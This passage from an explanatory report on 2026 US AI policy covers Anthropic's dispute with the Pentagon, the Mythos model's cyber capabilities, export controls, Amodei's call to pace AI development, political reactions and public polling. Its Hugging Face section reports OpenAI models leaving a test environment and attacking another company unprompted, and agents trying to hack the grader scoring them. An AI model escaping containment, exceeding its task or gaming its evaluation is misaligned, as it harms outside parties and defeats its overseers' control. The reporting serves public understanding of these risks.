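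The appeals court was much more deferential. In April it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. In September Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a risk. His reasons were that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that the two sides had disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an operation overseas (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority thought the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company supported regulation.

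Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She wrote that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not a supply chain risk under the law, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

The majority's best point is that a commander can't plan around a tool that might refuse an order. Two of its judges had also stressed AI's unpredictability at a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But every large language model is unpredictable, so unpredictability doesn't explain why the Pentagon excluded only Anthropic. If the Pentagon disliked the terms, it could have ended the contract, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch to another supplier.

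Fear of sabotage also doesn't easily explain the officials' behaviour. Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security a few days before he declared it a danger. He signed the designation on 3 March. The next day Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had written the memo, emailed Amodei about a new contract and said "we are very close here". Punishment, or pressure in a negotiation, explains their behaviour better. The appeals court may still be right about the law, since it was deciding how much freedom the 2018 act gives the defense secretary.

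After Lin's August ruling, Michael said Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. He was right, because the designation under the other law still stood. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department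 of War*.

The dispute is also some evidence that Anthropic's talk of safety is not only marketing. The company refused a term that Hegseth said other suppliers had never objected to, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. Anthropic told the court that the full measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Government lawyers replied that its valuation had risen. Refusing may therefore have helped the business in the end, but Amodei could hardly have counted on that at the time.

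### Was Mythos as dangerous as Anthropic claimed?

On 7 April, while both cases were under way, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. It said the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the companies behind important software needed time to fix the flaws first. It gave them access through Project Glasswing, which cost more than $100 million. Amodei discussed Mythos with senior White House officials on 17 April, even though Anthropic was suing the government. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA were starting to use the model.

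"Too dangerous to release" is also an excellent advertisement, especially when outsiders can't check it. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes a sceptic who thought Anthropic was "planting seeds in the hype garden". Gary Marcus himself doubted that Mythos had general human-level intelligence, but pointed out that AI can do harm without it. Others noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of hacking benchmarks, and that its release had caused no catastrophe. Even Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who had helped raise the alarm, put the odds that people had overstated Mythos's abilities at "50/50" in Wiblin, *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*

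Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model. The institute doesn't sell AI, although the British government has a partnership with Anthropic. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, describes a "step up" over earlier models, with the clearest gains in simulated attacks that have many stages. The journalist Tom Quinn pointed out that the tests showed that Mythos could attack vulnerable networks, but not whether it could do much against well-defended ones.

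In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed all the public evidence it could find on Mythos's cyber capabilities. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Chauvin, Barry and colleagues (2026) distinguished finding a flaw from turning it into a working attack. They concluded that Mythos's improvement at building attacks was real and large. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend and well ahead of GPT-5.5.

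They could not tell how much better Mythos was at finding flaws in practice. Organisations in Project Glasswing reported finding far more flaws, but spending on the search had also surged. Suppose a company finds 20 flaws a month for $100,000, then switches to Mythos, spends $1 million and finds 200. Each flaw still costs $5,000 to find, so the company might have found just as many by spending the extra money on its old methods.

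Anthropic therefore didn't invent the danger, but it may have exaggerated part of it. If the trend continued, other models would reach Mythos's level around November 2026 whatever Anthropic did, so holding Mythos back could give defenders time but could not keep the ability out of circulation. For that reason, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy wanted governments to respond to the trend as well as to Mythos. Its paper *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* called the trend a national security risk that required urgent action.

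Anthropic's own restriction lasted nine weeks. On 9 June the company released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with added safeguards. It kept the related Mythos 5 mostly for vetted organisations.

### No licences, then a ban

By then Trump had signed an order on AI and cybersecurity. He had planned to sign a broader one on 21 May but called off the ceremony that day, telling reporters, "I didn't like certain aspects of it" (SiliconANGLE, *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order*, 2026). Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, wrote that the change reportedly followed calls from Sacks and technology industry leaders. The Washington Times (2026) named Musk and Zuckerberg among the reported opponents and OpenAI as a supporter. If that is right, Musk's position had changed considerably since 2017, when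 he called for a regulator.

Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) explains that the order Trump signed on 2 June required agencies to design, by 1 August, a voluntary framework under which developers could show the government their most capable models before release. The order also provided for a clearinghouse on AI and cybersecurity, and for giving state and local authorities wider access to defensive AI tools.

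The government would get up to 30 days with a model before the developer shared it with other trusted partners. The draft had allowed longer, and companies reportedly feared delays to their products. The director of the NSA would decide which models to include, but the order gave no details of any safety tests, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026). It also stated that it created no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, as quoted in Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*

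Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on two models that Anthropic had already released. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that on 12 June the department told the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals "whether inside or outside the United States". The order relied on export control law, under which letting a foreigner use controlled technology can count as an export even if that person is in the United States. The ban covered Anthropic's foreign employees. To make sure it complied, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.

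Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. It replied that its own tests had found only a few already known bugs, according to DW. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reported that many AI and cybersecurity experts could not see what made these models uniquely risky.

The ban lasted 18 days. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic had agreed to security commitments meant to limit the misuse of Fable for hacking. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick said the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, a sense in which AI researchers do not use the word.

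There is a good case for the ban as safety policy. Anthropic had said that models of this class were dangerous without safeguards, and Epoch AI's findings partly support that claim. A government that learns of a way around the safeguards has a reason to take the model offline until someone fixes the problem. Commerce also ended the ban once it had commitments on that problem, as one would expect if it was worried about hacking.

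However, a ban on foreigners was a poor tool for this. An American criminal could use the same bypass, and the ban also covered harmless users, such as a German hospital that wanted to check its software. It removed the danger only because Anthropic could not easily sort its users by nationality. The public also had no way to judge whether the evidence justified the ban. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called it an escalation in the use of export controls, and other developers could not know what would trigger another ban.

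The ban's target and timing raise the suspicion that it was retaliation, as the Pentagon's label appears to have been, but the evidence is weaker. A different department acted, the NSA had continued to work with Anthropic, and the two sides settled the matter in under three weeks. Commerce seems to have had a technical concern, whereas the February posts attacked the company's attitude. The ban showed that Washington could take a frontier model off the market within hours, but the government had no law setting out the grounds in advance.

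Anthropic asked for such a law, saying government should have "the ability to block unsafe deployments" through a transparent and fair process based on technical facts, according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had just had to switch off its best product, so it had an obvious reason to prefer a fairer process. But it was still asking for the government to have binding power over its releases, and Altman had stopped making such requests by 2025.

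### OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face

On 16 July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced that an intruder had entered part of its systems earlier that week. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole attack. The intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no sign of tampering with its public models. It reported the break-in to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible.

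Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the attack. It had been testing their hacking abilities, with some of their usual safeguards lowered for the test. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (2026) reported that the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased one. According to Forlini's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), they had got out of an internal test environment and attacked another company without anyone telling them to. Altman called it "a significant security incident" (Fatimah, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, 2026).

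The damage seems to have been small, and Hugging Face used its own AI to detect and analyse the attack. The incident provides little evidence about the probability of extinction, but people had temporarily lost control of AI systems, which had harmed somebody outside the company that built them. In 2025 the Commerce Department had told its testing centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", and the incident made the risk of losing control easier to demonstrate. Amodei cited it in an essay that September.

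Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, did not blame OpenAI and said he believed there had been no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that he took the incident as proof that no company working in secret would solve AI safety and that defenders everywhere need broad access to AI. He had an interest in that conclusion because his company depends on people sharing models openly. Helen Toner, who directs a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, wanted OpenAI to publish "far more details" so that others could learn from the failure.

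Altman later said that OpenAI had paused its model training for a time. Reports from that week describe calls for limits on AI and questions about legal liability, but no government order against OpenAI like the one that had taken Fable offline in June. Export controls restrict who can use a model, and Trump's voluntary framework dealt with access before release. Neither covered the July attack, which happened during a company's own test. That is an important difference between the cases, although the treatment looks unequal because Commerce had acted against Anthropic over a possible misuse, while OpenAI's models had actually broken into another company.

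## September 2026: insiders raise the alarm and the president calls it a hoax

The July break-in at Hugging Face had alarmed specialists, but Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September started a national argument about extinction. Within six days, the heads of four rival AI companies had backed slower development, and Trump had called the danger a hoax.

### Coxon resigns and Hubinger agrees with him

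Coxon, who was 27, announced on X that he had resigned and was leaving the industry. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" by racing towards self-improving superintelligence. He also wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

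Coxon's main worry was recursive self-improvement, which he expected to produce systems that could "hack anything" and acquire real power, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026). The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* explains that he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure under which people do it, though he did not call it fake. This was probably worse for Anthropic than an accusation of fraud, because the company justifies its existence by arguing that a careful developer at the front makes the race safer, and Coxon was saying that the race undermines careful developers too.

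He was hard to accuse of marketing. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have become his, and that he said he had nothing more to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026) describes him as a former safety researcher, but he worked on pretraining, which makes models more capable. He could therefore testify firsthand about how fast the models were improving and what his colleagues said about it, though his testimony doesn't establish that his colleagues were right.

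Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic and was not resigning, reposted the message the same day. Fortune (2026) reported that he called Coxon "correct" about what staff believed and put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10 percent. His qualifications were less widely repeated than the number. TMTPost's *Anthropic研究员称AI未来十年“灭绝人类”概率超10%*, a summary in Chinese, reports that he gave this as a personal estimate, thought today's models posed little risk, and feared the superintelligence that self-improvement might produce. He also said that Anthropic had no solution to aligning such a system and was not clearly on track to find one. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) adds the condition that proper safeguards are missing. If Hubinger meant that, his overall estimate may be lower.

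X had displayed Coxon's post more than 115 million times by Wednesday and more than 150 million times by Thursday, though these counts don't measure how many people read it. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) asked why this warning spread when so many similar ones had not. The belief was not new, since Anthropic's own chief executive had signed the extinction statement in 2023, but that statement gave no number or date. This time the person in charge of the problem gave both, within hours and while still employed. Readers had also learned in July that AI models could break into a company without anyone asking them to. These differences seem enough to explain why the warning spread, although nobody can test that explanation.

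On Thursday 10 September, as Trump was leaving Dallas, reporters asked him whether he had concerns about AI causing human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he replied, according to Constantin. He worried instead about losing to China. That same week, the European Commission called for global rules, ahead of a meeting that Trump and Xi Jinping had planned for later in the month.

### Amodei's case for slowing down

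Two days later, on Saturday, Anthropic's chief executive published a 3,800-word essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Amodei (2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on safety can keep up. He gave two reasons for changing his mind.

One was speed. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it had become good at building the next generation of AI. As evidence, he linked to what Anthropic and OpenAI had published about their own research, which outsiders could not easily check.

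The other was the July attack, for which there was better evidence. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, had investigated it and published its findings in August. In Amodei's account, a swarm of AI agents behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". They attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and tried to hack the "grader" scoring them. The agents did little damage because they were not capable of more. Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He did not treat the attack as OpenAI's failure alone. Milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic, and he wanted every developer to act as if it had been responsible for this one.

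The botnet is an extrapolation, which he presents as a worry rather than a forecast. It assumes that capabilities will keep growing at the new speed while the agents' behaviour stays as bad as it was in July. The second assumption may be too gloomy, because companies had strong reasons to correct that behaviour after July, although nobody had shown that they knew how to.

Amodei dismissed the 2023 proposals to slow down because he thought developers would not have known what to do with the time. Studying the safety of the models of that time, he wrote, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can study how models go wrong. This is a fair point about research, but the organisers of the pause letter also wanted time to write shared safety rules and get outsiders to audit them. That work takes years,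 and some of it might have been in place by the summer of 2026 if it had started in 2023.

He thought that "an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. The slowdown this requires depends on how far away those capabilities are. If they are a year away at the present speed, gaining one year means halving the speed, and gaining two means cutting it to a third. If they are six months away, the speed must fall to a third or a fifth. If they are three years away, developers could gain a year by slowing down by only a quarter. Amodei promised that progress "will still seem fast", which fits the three-year case much better than the six-month one.

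His plan has three steps, and Anthropic committed itself to the first.

| Step | What it involves | Who had promised it by 16 September | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders work inside each company, check its safety practices, and report incidents | Anthropic, then OpenAI | No penalty for a company that changes its mind |
| Democratic coordination | Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress | Nobody | Competition law |
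| Global coordination | Democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, above all China | Nobody | Checking compliance, and Trump's opposition |

The first step goes further than the testing companies had accepted before. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's evaluators would have desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find. They would examine how Anthropic trains its models as well as the finished product. This matters because the July attack took place during an internal test.

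The second step could break competition law, because competitors who agree to hold back their products can look very much like a cartel. Amodei therefore asked the US government for a narrow waiver that would let companies discuss safety limits. Governments would only have to permit the talks, not join them. Constantin points out that the EU could not grant such a waiver because it abolished individual exemptions in 2004. Since then, it has offered informal protection for standards that competitors set together only when those standards concern sustainability.

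For the third step, Amodei described several possible agreements in order of difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would have the United States and its adversaries test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. The hardest would set a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. He compared this to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side its deterrent, and argued that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage. The comparison is weakest on inspection, because satellites could count missile silos but can't show how fast a model is improving its successor.

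### What his rivals did and did not promise

Altman answered the same day. He agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", called embedded evaluators a great idea, and said OpenAI would have them too and would share more soon. He added that pacing had been a main topic of discussion inside OpenAI for weeks. Musk posted "Dario is right" but made no commitment. Hassabis wrote that the details needed refining but the "direction is correct", according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026).

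Late on Sunday Altman went a little further. He wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", and that OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or a competition waiver before starting. He said the company would welcome a federal framework with consistent safety requirements, and needed the government's help mainly with international coordination. His position had changed a lot since May 2025, when he told the Senate that prior approval of models would be disastrous, but he was still asking for less than the licensing agency he had proposed in 2023. The word "consistent" may have been a hint about state laws, because OpenAI had opposed California's SB 1047 partly by arguing that state rules would differ from each other.

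None of these replies specified a rate of progress or a model that a company would hold back. They were still worth more than the signatures on the 2023 statement, because OpenAI's promise was specific enough that the public could tell if the company broke it. OpenAI also said it would not go public that year while it continued its safety work. A company may have other reasons to delay a listing, but the delay had a visible cost. Anthropic continued to prepare for its own listing.

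Dave Karpf, a scholar of technology and politics who often dissects technology executives' manifestos, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the danger worse. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) did not think the industry should police itself, even if Amodei's concern was genuine. Amodei had compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In a companion newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replied that those supervisors work only because the government can impose serious penalties. He also noted that Amodei was "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO", the company's first sale of shares to the public.

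Karpf is right about what Anthropic had done. An evaluator who finds something alarming can publish it, but cannot fine the company or stop a training run. Amodei partly agrees, since his essay calls on governments to require the same access at other frontier companies. They disagree about whether voluntary access is a useful start or a substitute that lets politicians avoid acting. It could easily become a substitute, judging by the record of the 2023 White House commitments.

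In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations thought the companies' competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. Martin used to help run the US Treasury's screening of foreign investments.

### From "more good than bad" to a "SICK conspiracy"

On Sunday 13 September, on his way home from Ireland, Trump spoke to reporters in milder terms than he had used in Dallas. He said he wouldn't downplay the concerns, and that AI would bring "more good than bad". Then he returned to the AI race, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" and that America was leading by a lot.

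By Monday, Trump's tone was harsher. In a series of social media posts, he wrote that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "is a HOAX". He said the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the country already had one. He also wrote that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres and that only China was happy about it. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that he compared the people asking for guardrails to those who warn about climate change, which he also calls a hoax.

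Trump's posts do not fit together well. He boasted that his administration had already stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things, and that it had tremendous criminal and regulatory power over the companies. The boast has some basis, since the Commerce Department had taken two Anthropic models offline for 18 days in June. But a government that intervenes against a dangerous model can't easily claim that the danger is invented. Trump could have argued that hacking is a real danger and only extinction is a hoax, but he did not draw that distinction.

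The conspiracy Trump alleged also grouped people who oppose data centres in their neighbourhoods with Anthropic and OpenAI, which are among the world's biggest users of data centres. The local opponents tend to worry about electricity bills, water and noise. By treating the two groups as one movement, Trump made the companies' request for safety rules look like opposition to building anything.

Vice President Vance responded differently the same day. He said there were obviously risks, that the administration was concerned, and that it wanted to "regulate smartly". But he found it weird that so many AI companies were begging the government to regulate them, and said it felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse". He had voiced the same suspicion in Paris in 2025, and a person can share it without thinking the danger is a hoax.

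Also on Monday, Trump telephoned Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, who was being interviewed on stage at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles. Huang put him on speakerphone in front of thousands of executives, investors and founders. Trump told them that "the robots will not be taking over" and that data centres make people and states wealthy (Kobie, 2026, *Trump says AI concerns a "hoax" in on stage call*). Huang, whose company sells most of the chips used in those data centres, agreed that there was too much alarm. Technology shares had slipped that morning because investors feared that data centre construction would slow.

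The summit shares its name with the podcast David Sacks co-hosts. The week before, as Coxon's post spread, Sacks and his co-hosts had suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop", a military term for an operation to manipulate people's beliefs. Basu describes this and Sacks's older accusation against rich donors as part of a story spreading among Trump's Silicon Valley allies that someone had manufactured the panic.

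Insiders clearly coordinated to some extent. More than a thousand employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July, Amodei linked to it and borrowed its phrase for his title, and OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks. But they did this openly, and people who agree often act together. Coxon, who started the episode, is harder to explain if the warnings were a publicity campaign before a share sale. A company planning such a campaign would hardly begin with an employee accusing it of gambling with everyone's lives, followed by its own head of alignment saying that he was right and that the company had no solution.

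### Why would an industry ask for rules that could ruin it?

In one of Monday's posts, Trump asked when in the history of business an industry's leaders had called for regulation that would bankrupt them if strongly implemented.

Trump's claim that the rules would ruin the companies conflicts with his calling the alarm a hoax, because company leaders must be badly frightened to ask for rules that would ruin them. It also conflicts with Vance's suspicion that the rules are a Trojan horse, which would mean the companies expect to gain from them.

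Companies have several times asked for regulation they expected to survive, though industries have rarely asked for their own ruin. Philip Morris supported the 2009 law that let the US Food and Drug Administration regulate tobacco, and smaller rivals complained that it would protect the leader's market share. In 1986 DuPont, the largest maker of the gases that were destroying the ozone layer, publicly supported international limits while hoping to sell substitutes, so it stood to gain from rules that addressed a real danger.

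Amodei's proposal belongs with these cases. The simplest answer to Trump is that nobody had asked for ruin. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and that a coordinated version would not sacrifice anyone's commercial advantage or America's lead. If every company slows down equally, each keeps its position relative to the others.

Fear plausibly explains why companies would want any limits. A company that fears a catastrophe may race because its rivals do, yet still ask for a rule that stops everyone, itself included. Companies may also fear for their business. Nick Reese, a former Department of Homeland Security official, told the Associated Press that people tolerate significant AI failures but not airline crashes. If companies expect a disaster to end that tolerance, they have reason to prefer moderate rules now to a ban later.

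The less flattering answers start from Anthropic's position in September 2026, when, as Karpf points out, it was winning. It had made a profit two quarters in a row and was preparing to tell investors that it could sell into a $30 trillion market. A rule that freezes everyone in place benefits the leader most, and Trent (2026) wrote in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that slowing the frontier "functions like a moat". Kobie mentions experts who suspected the companies of promoting Anthropic before its share sale, of trying to regulate themselves, or of wanting to stop challengers such as China from catching up.

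These motives may well be present, but they explain the essay better than they explain the events. If pacing mainly protected Anthropic's lead, Altman and Musk had little reason to agree to it, unless they hoped it would slow Anthropic more than themselves. The share-sale theory has to explain why a chief executive would tell future investors that products like his could soon do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Investors may conclude only that the product is powerful, but they might equally conclude that someone will have to pay for the damage.

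Amodei had also asked for rules when the idea was less popular. He told the Senate in July 2023 that AI needed regulation, and by June 2026 he was complaining in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions react to AI as slowly as Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. Altman had dropped his request for licensing once the government lost interest, but Amodei persisted under an administration that punished his company. His persistence is decent evidence that he means it. Restraint would be better evidence, and on 30 November Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic had delayed training.

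### How the parties lined up, and who didn't

Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats, quickly took up the warnings. On Sunday 13 September he said on television that Congress should act decisively to slow AI development, "as the CEOs have recently acknowledged". The next day, seven weeks before the midterm elections, Trump accused Democrats of stoking the panic. According to Basu, Trump put it in the same category as the Russia investigation, climate change and his impeachments, which turned a dispute about how fast to train AI models into a question of loyalty to him.

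*Hey Dario* (2026), an editorial in the conservative Washington Free Beacon, called Amodei possibly the most annoying chief executive in the country and labelled him "the effective altruist". Its headline used an insult that a Fox News host had once aimed at the basketball player LeBron James. Little of the editorial was about whether AI could escape control. It presented Amodei to conservative readers as a political opponent, although Musk, whom few of them would have considered a Democrat, had just said that Amodei was right.

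The Republican leaders of Congress did not use Trump's language but mostly agreed with him. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that on Tuesday 15 September Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, called fears of AI wiping out humanity overstated. He said companies that wanted to slow down should do so and could regulate themselves, but that a moratorium would lose America its edge over China. Amodei had not asked for a moratorium. He had asked Washington for legal permission that companies might need if they slowed down together, as Johnson seemed to recommend. Johnson also said that he and Trump were "summoning" AI leaders to the White House, which led to a voluntary accord.

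In the Senate, the Republican leader, John Thune, was working on an AI bill with the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar but did not know whether it would gain support. His deputy, John Barrasso, saw nothing ready for a vote. Ted Cruz, who had tried to block state AI laws in 2025, was helping with the Thune bill and wondered whether the parties could agree. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on his committee, was not part of the negotiations. She wanted strong federal standards and independent testing, and opposed overriding state laws with anything weaker.

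Other Republicans were further from the president. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who was retiring and had no primary voters to fear, rejected the word "hoax". He wanted the industry to start something like a Manhattan Project to work out its own rules, some of which Congress could then turn into law with consequences for companies that broke them. Several bills also had a sponsor from each party:

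- Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wanted large developers to publish how they deal with catastrophic risks. Their bill would also override state laws on AI development for three years.
- Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal wanted the Energy Department to test advanced AI for dangers including loss of control. Hawley said the administration was already doing some of this informally and he wanted to firm it up.
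- Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, wanted powerful models to have a "kill switch", and the Department of Homeland Security to have the power to order a shutdown.

Moran and Lieu's bill would have created the authority to halt a model, which had been dropped from almost every earlier proposal. A Republican could apparently support that in the same week that the president called the danger a hoax. Democrats were divided too. Some disliked the Obernolte–Trahan bill because it would override state laws, while Jeffries cited Trahan's work as an example of what the party was doing.

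On Tuesday Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and the socialist senator Bernie Sanders both appeared at a "Pro-Human AI Assembly" in Washington, where Trahan said her bill should "just be the start". Bannon had signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. Republican senators held their weekly policy lunch the same day, and several said they had not discussed AI regulation in any depth.

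## What the public believes, and why worry has rarely become a priority

Republican senators who had barely discussed AI regulation by mid-September 2026 were in line with their voters' priorities, though not with their opinions. Most Americans tell pollsters that they worry about AI, and large majorities want the government to control it, but very few name AI when asked which issues matter most to them. An issue's salience is how high people rank it among the issues that decide their vote. Politicians who want to be re-elected have more reason to watch an issue's salience than how much people worry about it.

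The Argument, an American political magazine, surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Of these voters, 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, while 6 percent put AI among their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

### How 27, 63 and 73 percent can all be true

That September, two other pollsters found much higher figures for what looks like the same fear. Public First polled Americans online for Politico from 13 to 15 September, while Trump was calling the danger a hoax. According to Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a Chinese-language report from the Russian state news agency, 17 percent thought it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity and another 46 percent saw a high or moderate risk, for a total of 63 percent. A further 15 percent saw a small risk, 7 percent saw none,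 and the rest could not answer.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, reports that 73 percent of adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, with 38 percent very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned.

Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent would not call it likely, but would probably call it a moderate risk and would certainly have grounds for concern. Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher whose estimate of more than 10 percent drew wide attention, might well have been among the 73 percent of voters polled by The Argument who did not say extinction was likely. "Concerned" is the easiest of the three terms to agree with because it describes a feeling, and Quinnipiac made agreement even easier by asking about something that "could potentially" happen.

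Two older surveys show how much the answer options matter. In June 2018 the political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 American adults to rate the long-run effect of machines that can do nearly all human work, on a scale from extremely good to extremely bad. They described the worst option as possibly meaning human extinction, and only 12 percent chose it. In April 2023 YouGov asked how likely each of nine possible causes of human extinction was.

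| Who asked, and when | Who answered | What they agreed to | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Dafoe, June 2018 | 2,000 US adults | The effect will be extremely bad, possibly extinction | 12% |
| YouGov, April 2023 | US adults | AI is at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity | 44% |
| Jain, May–June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| Public First for Politico, September 2026 | Americans online | There is at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% |
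| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | US adults | Very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

Changes in opinion can't be the main reason the last three rows differ, because YouGov got a higher figure than The Argument three years earlier, when AI was far weaker. Events could still explain some of the difference, since The Argument polled people before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and before Coxon resigned from Anthropic.

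The YouGov survey also gives a reason not to treat such answers as forecasts. A quarter of respondents thought an alien invasion was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, and 62 percent said the same of an act of God. People who answer like this probably mean that a disaster is imaginable and would be terrible. Their answers about AI are still worth knowing, but they are not comparable with a researcher's estimate of 5 percent.

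News outlets also reword poll results. An editor could report 17, 63 or 78 percent from the Politico poll, depending on how much risk they count. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported "at least a moderate risk" as fear. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) rounded the same figure up to about two-thirds.

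### The same question, asked again

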